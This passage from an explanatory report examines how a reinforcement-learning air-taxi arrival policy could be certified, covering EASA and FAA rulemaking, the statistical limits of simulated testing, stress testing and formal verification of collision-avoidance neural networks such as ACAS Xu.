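| Position error | none | none; standard deviations of up to 100 m in a separate test |
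| Wind | none | none |
| Other aircraft | same network | same network |

The tests went beyond the training conditions in entry headings and waiting times. The headings probably matter little, because aircraft turn through many headings after they enter. The longer waits could matter more, because traffic may settle into patterns in 1,000 seconds that never form in 250.

The applicant has to state which combinations of conditions can occur and how often, not just the range of each condition. A policy may handle 25 aircraft or large position errors but fail when both occur together. Dividing seven conditions into just five bands each gives 78,125 combinations.

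The last row is unusual for an aircraft system. If the ODD includes other aircraft's software, an operator that installs a new network in half its fleet puts the other half outside the conditions it was assured for. Updating the whole fleet overnight would avoid the mixture, but it would change every aircraft at once. If several operators shared a vertiport, each would depend on its competitors' update schedules unless the certificate covered mixed traffic from the start.

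### What Europe has proposed

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public consultation on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and its technical scope is supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Reinforcement learning is to follow later.

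The proposal, NPA 2025-07, also stops short of full automation. It covers only Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, and at Level 2, it can decide and act automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time (EASA, 2026).

The vertiport policy thus falls outside the proposal because it was trained by reinforcement learning, and possibly also because of how much it decides. A pilot on board who could override each turn might bring the system down to Level 2, but it would still be a reinforcement learning system. The pilot would also need to notice a bad turn within seconds, and after the pilot took over, the other aircraft would have a kind of neighbour they never met in training. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

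EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the document extends the technical guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It also covers Level 3 and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby's account of the paper's opening chapters, describes Levels 3A and 3B. At Level 3A, a person watches from a distance and can step in after an alert. At Level 3B, nobody is involved, and a separate technical system must take over oversight. A vertiport arrival controller who responds to alerts would suggest 3A. The alert would have to come early enough for the controller to understand the traffic and act, which is demanding when aircraft can close at 26 metres per second.

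The same account describes a possible one-step reduction in the assurance level required of systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply where a system's failure could have the most catastrophic effects, so it would not cover an arrival policy whose errors can cause a mid-air collision.

A concept paper sets out what EASA expects to ask for, but it is not law. Formal rules come through a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. NPA 2025-07 is that task's first proposal, and a second, which EASA had planned for 2026, is to fit the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first, for which the comment period closed in March.

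An arrival system would probably need the second proposal in several areas. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists aircraft design, air taxi operations, drones, air traffic management and aerodromes among the areas whose rules are due for amendment. The network runs on the aircraft, the entrance signal may come from a ground service, and the pad belongs to the vertiport. Each could fall under different rules, but the landing zone is exclusive only if all three work together.

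Applicants can proceed before the whole framework is in place. According to Issue 02 of the concept paper (2024), EASA can apply such guidance to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the regulator and applicant will settle a point the rules don't yet cover. EASA advises regulators to ask early for the intended function, the operating limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and a plan for monitoring in service. From the published work, an applicant could describe the vertiport policy's intended function well but could say very little about how it would be monitored in service.

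### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA's main statement on the subject is its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The vertiport policy is learned AI, so each version could go through approval as a fixed product. The FAA favours an incremental approach, starting with lower-risk uses, and intends to rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap contains no detailed requirements for a reinforcement learning policy that steers passenger aircraft.

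According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was part of the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, as were Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

Both also have a stake in a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and reviewed the existing standards, and what a new one would need, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a full draft was open for comment from 1 August 2025. At an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

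Even when finished, ED-324/ARP6983 will not fully cover reinforcement learning. EUROCAE is drafting a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard, with a target date of 30 June 2027. A developer who wanted to certify a learned arrival policy before then would have to agree the evidence with the regulator case by case, starting with which of the six properties the network itself must guarantee and which will be enforced by other systems.

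## How much can simulation prove?

The most direct evidence that a policy keeps aircraft apart is a large number of simulated flights in which they stayed apart. A short calculation shows how limited a claim those flights can support.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that every run has the same unknown probability p of containing an accident, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the value of p at which its chance has dropped to 5%, solve

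(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n simulated runs without an accident give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of an accident per run. If the true probability were higher than that, fewer than one test series in 20 would be free of accidents. The true probability may be far lower, but the runs alone can't show that. A single accident would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

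Waltz and colleagues recorded no accidents after adding the gate check, but they do not restate the number of runs for that repeat study. If they used as many as in the original study, there were 180 runs, 30 at each of six traffic sizes, and the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/180, or 1.7% per run.

Bounding the accident rate per flight hour requires estimating the hours flown. If the average time in the airspace grows linearly from 220 seconds with five aircraft to 1,000 seconds with 30, the 30 runs with five aircraft total about nine flight hours, and the 30 runs with 30 aircraft total 250. The runs at all six traffic levels total roughly 650 hours. Dividing 3 by 650 gives a bound of about 5 accidents per 1,000 flight hours.

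The assumed sixth traffic size has little effect on the bounds. Without it, there would be 150 runs and about 530 hours, and the bounds would rise to 2% per run and 5.6 per 1,000 hours.

It is reasonable to treat the runs as independent, because each draws its gates, headings and speeds at random. The assumption that every run has the same probability of an accident is much weaker, because every accident in the original study happened with 20 or more aircraft. The runs with light traffic mostly increase the total number of runs and provide little evidence about safety in heavy traffic.

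| Clean runs counted | Number | 95% upper bound per run |
|---|---|---|
| All six traffic sizes | 180 | 1.7% |
| 20 or more aircraft | 90 | 3.3% |
| 30 aircraft | 30 | 9.5% |

In the heaviest traffic, the results are compatible with an accident in nearly one run in ten. The hourly bound is even less reliable, because the thirty aircraft in a run share the same traffic, which makes their roughly eight flight hours closer to one independent trial than to eight.

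The runs do show that the gate check helps. If it made no difference, the chance of all eight runs with accidents falling in the original study would be about one in 280.

### Three billion hours

By the rule of three, a policy would have to fly three billion hours without a collision to show, by counting collisions, that it meets the certification limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year. At that rate, all the world's jets together would take about 40 years to fly three billion hours.

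The arrival study is also too small to support less demanding comparisons. US general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one mid-air collision per four million flight hours. Showing that the arrival policy is no worse than that would take 12 million flight hours without a collision, or about 18,000 repeats of the study.

### Simulating encounters instead of hours

Most flight hours contain no conflict at all, so developers of collision avoidance systems simulate only the minutes when two aircraft come near each other. They can then split the collision rate into parts:

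collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance of an NMAC in an encounter × chance that an NMAC is a collision

Katz and colleagues estimate that the last factor is less than 0.1. If an aircraft has one encounter every ten flight hours, the chance of an NMAC in each encounter must be at most one in ten million to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, since 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹. Thirty million encounters without an NMAC, each lasting about a minute, would support that.

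This works only if the simulated encounters, which are generated by an encounter model, resemble real ones. Researchers built the encounter models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They extracted the encounters and fitted two linked probability models to them. One generates the starting positions, speeds and headings, and the other generates how each aircraft's motion changes from moment to moment. The models preserve dependencies in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

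The usual score is the risk ratio, which Brittain and colleagues also used for their New York policy. Katz and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, TCAS, the collision avoidance system airliners now carry, reduced collision risk about eightfold when one aircraft had it (a risk ratio of 0.125) and 62-fold when both did (0.016).

A risk ratio depends heavily on the encounters used to calculate it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results comparing ACAS X with TCAS. ACAS X had 17% fewer NMACs than TCAS over 75 million encounters, and 54% fewer over 100,000 much harder encounters, in which NMACs were about 100 times as common.

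Comparing two policies on the same encounters is easier than establishing how safe either one is. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison at Amazon Prime Air of two geometric detect-and-avoid (DAA) rules that steer a drone away from crewed aircraft. The first rule steers away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to pass. The drone's cameras measure direction well but distance badly, so the second rule steers away from the whole plane in which the other aircraft could plausibly be. The second rule did substantially better, but the comparison does not establish how often a drone would meet such encounters, so it cannot give a collision rate.

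This method suits vertiport arrivals poorly. Modellers do not have years of air taxi radar tracks to learn from, and Katz and colleagues note that modellers have to rely on expert knowledge for new types of aircraft. Standard encounters also involve two aircraft, while an aircraft using the arrival policy may encounter 24 others. The policy also shapes the encounters themselves. The positions of aircraft that have circled the pad for ten minutes depend on all their earlier turns, so a modeller cannot draw realistic starting positions without first running the policy.

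The choice of baseline can also make the risk ratio misleading. If aircraft with no separation system all flew straight at one pad, they would have so many NMACs that a policy could have an excellent risk ratio and still be dangerous.

Developers also use encounter models in training, and a model used in training is less independent as a test. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to correct a table of collision avoidance values for dense traffic. They took the angles at which other aircraft approached from a million encounters generated by an encounter model. A policy trained this way could exploit quirks of the model that real traffic lacks.

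### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the run in reality / probability of the run in the test

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 includes a sudden turn by the other aircraft. A tester puts that turn into half of 1,000 simulated encounters. Of the encounters with the turn, 20 end in a collision, and none of the others do. Each collision is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for making the turn more common, so the estimated collision probability is 20 × 0.002/1,000, or 4 in 100,000. At that rate, plain simulation would produce an average of one collision per 25,000 encounters.

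The hard part is knowing which events to make more frequent. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose them at each step from the current situation. In their aircraft test, one plane had a collision avoidance system, and the network controlled how fast an intruder climbed or descended over 40 steps. They ran ten million plain simulations to establish the true failure probability, which was about 2.2 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 simulations per attempt, and the table shows averages over ten attempts.

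| Method | Average error, with sign | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | +30% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy method, same disturbances in every state | −18% | 26% |
| Earlier method based on reinforcement learning | −91% | 91% |
| Network of Delecki and colleagues | −5% | 18% |

The method in the third row reported, on average, less than a tenth of the true failure probability. An importance sampler that misses one kind of failure gives too low an estimate, and the error can't be detected from its output. The cross-entropy method had a milder form of this problem because it mostly sampled intruders approaching from below and undersampled those from above.

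Long runs with many aircraft are harder, because a run's weight is a product over all its random choices. If a test makes each of 40 disturbances twice as likely as in reality, the weight is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. An arrival run with 30 aircraft and noisy positions contains around 60,000 random numbers, two per aircraft per second for about 1,000 seconds.

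*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion in language models. The method looks for failures caused by randomness in the model's own choices. The vertiport network, by contrast, makes no random choices in flight, so its rare failures would have to come from the traffic and the sensors.

Another way to run fewer simulations is to train a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome of a run with less computation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies this to a neural network that detects runways, fitting a surrogate to a small number of tests and then sampling from it. Only two quantities varied in those tests, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, whereas a simulation of 30 arriving aircraft has 90, since each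 aircraft has a gate, a heading and a speed.

Symmetry can make such a problem smaller. The method in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) rotates and shifts each arrangement of obstacles into one standard frame, so a surrogate model trained on a single drone mission also works for others. The surrogate predicts how close the drone will pass to an obstacle, and the method runs only the riskiest cases in the computationally intensive simulator. It came first in the 2024 and 2025 rounds of a drone-testing competition and second in 2026. The same approach should work for the vertiport, because its four gates are symmetrical.

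### Searching for the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing turns reinforcement learning against the system under test. The tester freezes the policy and trains an adversary that controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or the other aircraft's turns. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the adversary receives

- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not;
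- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, at every step.

The distance penalty guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure. The logarithms guide it towards plausible accidents. Without them, it would find many absurd failures, such as an aircraft suddenly diving at its neighbour. One disturbance with a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, while three with a probability of 0.05 each score −9.0 together, so the adversary receives a smaller penalty for the single rare event.

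Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. It found an NMAC in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain simulation found none in the same computing time. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded and are not estimates of risk. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system is safe, because it may have missed a failure.

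One of the three-aircraft failures is particularly relevant to arrivals. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each pair exchanges messages about which will climb and which will descend. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, got the same instruction, and gained no vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem, but no two-aircraft test could have revealed it.

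The method needs no access to the system's internals, so it also works on neural networks. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) lets the adversary alter the camera images that a network receives, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. For the vertiport network, an adversary could choose when and how new aircraft enter and how large the position errors are. Rewarding the adversary for the longest wait instead of the closest approach would test liveness.

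Stress testing can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters for each search, they found ten in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. An operator that retrains its arrival network could similarly search for situations that the old version handled but the new one does not.

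### A learned policy against a simple rule

Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, made the kind of comparison that the arrival study lacks, but for the related task of deciding when an air taxi should divert. They simulated up to 100 aircraft at a time over New York, with wind, batteries that might run out, and a region where aircraft could lose the ability to navigate, which they placed in the path of most of the planned traffic.

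The rule checks whether the aircraft has enough energy and whether a hazard lies ahead. If either check fails, it looks for the shortest acceptable route through the corridor network. If there is none, it looks for a direct path to the nearest vertiport. The two learned policies can adjust the heading by one or five degrees at a time.

| Decisions made by | Aircraft that reached a vertiport | Spread (two standard deviations) |
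|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, SACD-A | 95.2% | ±1.1 points |
| Learned policy, D2MAV-A | 91.6% | ±1.3 points |
| Rule | 76.1% | ±6.1 points |
| Nobody (original flight plan) | 46.2% | not given |

Under the rule, 21.8% of aircraft lost control, compared with 0.07% under the better learned policy, but part of this gap may come from how the rule was set up. It accepted routes with a hazard value of up to 0.2, and lowering that threshold made more aircraft run out of energy on longer routes. A rule with more freedom to fly around the hazard might have narrowed the gap.

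Alvarez and colleagues also report drawbacks. Some of the learned routes were odd enough that they may be unsuitable for real operations. Training took more than 266 million hours of simulated flight, and the reward needed careful tuning. At one stage, a network that was learning to save energy became worse at avoiding the hazard, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They responded by increasing the store of past experience from four to eight million steps. Retraining a network to fix one failure can bring back another, so certification requires repeating every earlier test.

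### When the simulator is wrong

With computing on that scale, three billion simulated hours no longer looks impossible. It is about 11 times what Alvarez and colleagues used for training. The harder question is whether those hours would count, because every bound so far applies to the simulated vertiport. For the real one,

real accident rate = rate in situations the simulator covers + frequency of other situations × chance of an accident in them

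Suppose an event that the simulator leaves out occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and the policy has an accident in one of every 100 such events. These events alone would cause one accident per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the certification limit. More simulated hours would reduce only the uncertainty in the accident rate from events the simulator includes.

The arrival tests had no wind, which could bring aircraft too close together. In still air, aircraft circling at 13 metres per second and passing a given point every 11.5 seconds are 150 metres apart. Where the circle takes them into a headwind of 5 metres per second, their ground speed drops to 8 metres per second and the same interval leaves only 92 metres between them, which counts as an incident. The policy would react to the shrinking gap, but only by turning. The published tests also left out steady position errors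 and aircraft running another company's network.

A simulator can also overestimate risk. Lee and colleagues' model left out the early warnings that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so it probably produced more sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft than occur in real flight.

Measurements from real flights can correct some of these errors. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) uses importance weights to predict a policy's real performance from simulated runs, giving more weight to situations that are more common in reality than in the simulator. This helps if the simulator produces the right situations in the wrong proportions, but not if it never produces some situations at all, because there are no simulated runs of them to reweight.

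### What real flights add

Real flights add little evidence. On one charge each, the five small drones in the arrival study could fly for a combined total of about 35 minutes. If they did so without an accident, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about five per flight hour.

The value of flight tests is in checking the simulator. The team behind ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters. On their own, these would show only that the failure rate is below about 1% per encounter. Katz and colleagues explain that the team used the data to update and validate its simulation tools, and that the flights also uncovered several performance problems. Waltz and colleagues could have used their drone flights in a similar way, by comparing the measured distances between drones with the simulator's predictions, but they published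 a video of the flights instead.

After the scripted flights, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that, despite all the earlier simulation, the traffic alert logic needed changes and the tracking software needed adjustment. Monitoring continues in service through the reports that TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast each time they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre.

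A vertiport could follow the same path, starting with light traffic and a human supervisor and adding aircraft as the evidence grows. Incidents are more useful than accidents at this stage because they are more common. A fleet of 20 aircraft flying five hours a day each collects 3,000 flight hours in a month. If no two aircraft came within 100 metres of each other in that time, the true rate of such incidents would very probably be below one per 1,000 hours. The same fleet would need about 82,000 years to collect three billion hours.

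Performance in light traffic is weak evidence of performance in heavy traffic, so each increase in density is largely a new test. Supervision also removes some of the evidence, because once a controller steps in, nobody can see whether the policy would have resolved the conflict by itself. Engineers can replay the situation in the simulator from that moment, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

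Retraining also resets the count. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle of testing and adjusting ACAS X, in which the expense of repeating the simulations after each change was itself a problem. Flight hours take longer to replace than simulations, which can run overnight. If the 20-aircraft operator replaced its network every three months, no version would accumulate more than about 9,000 flight hours, enough to show a rate of no more than one event in 3,000 hours.

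## Can the neural network itself be verified?

Simulation samples some of the situations a policy may meet, while formal verification tries to settle all of them at once. For a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, it answers the question

for every x in X, is f(x) in Y?

X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can run the network on each of them. A verification tool either proves that every input in X gives an output in Y, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

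### A network with two neurons

To explain their method, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

output = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and outputs zero.

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the output must not exceed 1. The quickest check uses interval bounds, which carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. It allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which is impossible because one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1.

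Case-splitting removes the impossible combination. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is inactive and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is inactive and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The limit therefore holds for every x in the range. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would produce a counterexample at x = 1.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, tools split a neuron only when the bounds are inconclusive, and one split often tightens the bounds enough to settle many other neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the rest. They also proved the general problem NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

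### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its table of advisories took up more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers had compressed it into 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network covered one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation (nine values).

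Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five advisories, and the one with the lowest score was chosen. The advisories were "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
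|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
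| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: only "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

Reluplex also proved three more properties on one network each. The first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing.

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce for that input. The developers planned to retrain the network.

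### Correct advisories, unsafe flights

Each of these properties describes a single run of a network, and none refers to a collision. In flight, the network issues an advisory, the aircraft moves, and a network runs again a second later. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

The assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every advisory immediately. An NMAC meant the two aircraft were within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation.

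The method works backwards from NMACs. Bak and Tran divided all possible NMACs into about 1.3 million small sets and calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the drone would have received the advisory that led to the NMAC. They then repeated this step. If no earlier states remain, the NMACs in that set are unreachable. If the search reaches a state in which the two aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite.

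The search found such encounters within a minute, and they still ended in NMACs when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one, a slow drone received a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. The "intruder straight ahead" properties cannot rule this out, because they require a turn advisory whether or not the turn would prevent an NMAC. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder coming from behind, and the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path.

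In a third encounter, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump was the cause. The vertiport arrival policy's observations contain the same jump, because a neighbour's scaled direction changes from 1 to −1 or back when the neighbour passes directly behind an aircraft.

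They then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. They proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second), which is faster than an airliner cruises. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found counterexamples again. A separate proof took one minute and covered a drone at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185, both about the speed of an air taxi.

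Even these proofs have a gap, because they check the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks would fix this, but it would take more work.

Random simulation was much worse at finding the failures. Developers originally evaluated the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran many batches of that size under their own assumptions. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, a batch contained 0.07 NMACs on average. About 93% of batches would therefore contain none, and a developer who ran only one would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

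### What tools could handle by 2026

Verification tools have become far faster since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on the main track's 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%. The ten ACAS Xu properties now make up 186 queries, and three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

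A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some queries about it allowed only one pixel of an image to change. The best tool answered 63% of the queries on a set of much smaller image networks, which the organisers chose because they are hard to verify.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, made no such errors. A certifier would have to trust the tool as well as the network, so the organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

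These tools mostly analyse single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this the most mature kind of verification for learned policies, but point out that it cannot cover effects that build up over a flight.

It can still be worth proving properties of single decisions. The competition's new specification language allows queries about several copies of one network, which suits the arrival policy because every aircraft runs the same network. A developer could use it to check whether both aircraft turn right in every head-on encounter within a stated range of distances and speeds. A proof would let a regulator check a convention that is otherwise hidden in the network's weights, but it would cover only two aircraft for one second.

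### Following the loop forwards

Closed-loop reachability analysis extends the proof from one decision to a whole flight. It starts with a set of possible states, for example all positions within 10 metres of a gate and all speeds from 10 to 16 metres per second. A tool bounds the turns the network can output anywhere in that set, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set containing every state the aircraft could be in one second later. The tool repeats this step, and if no set includes two aircraft within 100 metres of each other, separation holds throughout the period analysed.

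The difficulty is that the bounds loosen at every step. Suppose a tool can bound each turn of the arrival policy only to within half a degree per second either side of the true value. For an aircraft flying at 13 metres per second, the uncertainty in its sideways position grows as follows if all these errors fall on the same side:

| Time | Sideways uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 10 s | ±6 m |
| 30 s | ±51 m |
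| 60 s | ±200 m |

After a minute, the analysis can no longer rule out an incident between two aircraft that are actually 300 metres apart, and flights in the busiest vertiport tests averaged over 1,000 seconds. The real policy would correct this kind of drift, but simple bounds do not preserve the link between each position and the turn chosen there, so they leave out the correction. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but each piece needs its own analysis.

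*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes an alternative that can prove safety over unlimited time. It divides the states into a finite number of cells and works out which cells can lead to which. The system is safe if no chain of cells leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one. Bak and Tran cite an analysis of this type that took 227 hours of processor time and used 74 million cells for a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with fixed speeds.

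Another way to avoid the time limit is to analyse the aircraft's motion separately from the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an existing proof of which climb and descent advisories are safe in which situations. The tool then only has to check that each individual advisory the network can issue is one the proof allows in that situation. It found a network that unsafely told an aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Before the method could be applied to arrivals, somebody would have to prove which turns are safe for any arrangement of 25 aircraft around a pad.

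### Why the arrival policy is harder

The ACAS Xu analysis involved one controlled aircraft and one intruder that flew straight. At the vertiport, every aircraft turns in response to all the others. Each adds four variables to the state: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The table shows how quickly the problem grows, with every state variable divided into just ten bands in the last column.

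| Aircraft | State variables | Network inputs | Curved functions in one decision | Cells to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 27 | 1,920 | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 20 | 81 | 4,800 | 10²⁰ |
| 25 | 100 | 441 | 24,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

A tool that checks a billion cells a second would need a tenth of a second for two aircraft and about 3,000 years for five. Because all the aircraft run the same network, the tool could skip arrangements that differ only in which aircraft is which. For 25 aircraft, this divides the number of cells by about 10²⁵ but still leaves 10⁷⁵.

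The network is also harder to bound than those of ACAS Xu. Its LSTM layers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so splitting a neuron into two cases doesn't make it exactly linear. For 25 aircraft, the network applies its LSTM layers 75 times per decision, once for each of 24 neighbours at each of three moments, and then once more for each moment. Each application evaluates 320 of these functions and multiplies many of the results together, which loosens the bounds further.

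Recurrent policies can be even harder to verify. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that carries its memory through a whole flight can respond differently to the same observation depending on what happened earlier. A verifier has to work out which memories can occur, and they show that measuring exactly how many of these lead to unwanted actions is computationally infeasible. The vertiport network avoids this problem because it starts afresh at every decision and reads only three observations. A tool can therefore lay it out as one long network without loops, although it needs a different layout for each number of neighbours.

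The order of the neighbours also complicates verification. The network processes the nearest one last, so when two neighbours swap ranks, the inputs change order and the turn may change abruptly. If three neighbours are at almost the same distance, as often happens when aircraft circle a pad, a tool has to check six orders.

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, so a set of states leads to at most five different turns. The arrival policy can output any turn between −5 and 5 degrees, so a set of states leads to a continuous range of turns. Aircraft also enter and land during the analysis, which changes the number of variables.

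Finally, a proof needs a hard limit on the sensor errors. The noise in the vertiport tests followed a normal distribution, which has no such limit. With a standard deviation of 20 metres, an error exceeds 60 metres about once in 370 readings, and each aircraft takes two readings per neighbour per second. A proof that assumed errors of at most 60 metres would not cover the seconds in which a larger error occurred.

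### Proving pairs and adding them up

Existing methods could verify the network for two aircraft. Bak and Tran's method of rounding the state only requires running the network, so it also works with LSTMs. But aircraft that are safe in pairs can be unsafe as a group, because avoiding one neighbour may leave no room to avoid another. Roux and colleagues tried six ways of combining two-aircraft costs, and all of them failed in larger groups.

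A two-aircraft proof can cover a larger group if a traffic rule makes each aircraft responsible for one neighbour at a time. On a one-way circle, for example, each could be responsible for the gap to the aircraft ahead. The proof would have to show that a follower keeps its distance from any leader that behaves within stated limits, and that the follower stays within those limits too. It would then apply to every aircraft on the circle.

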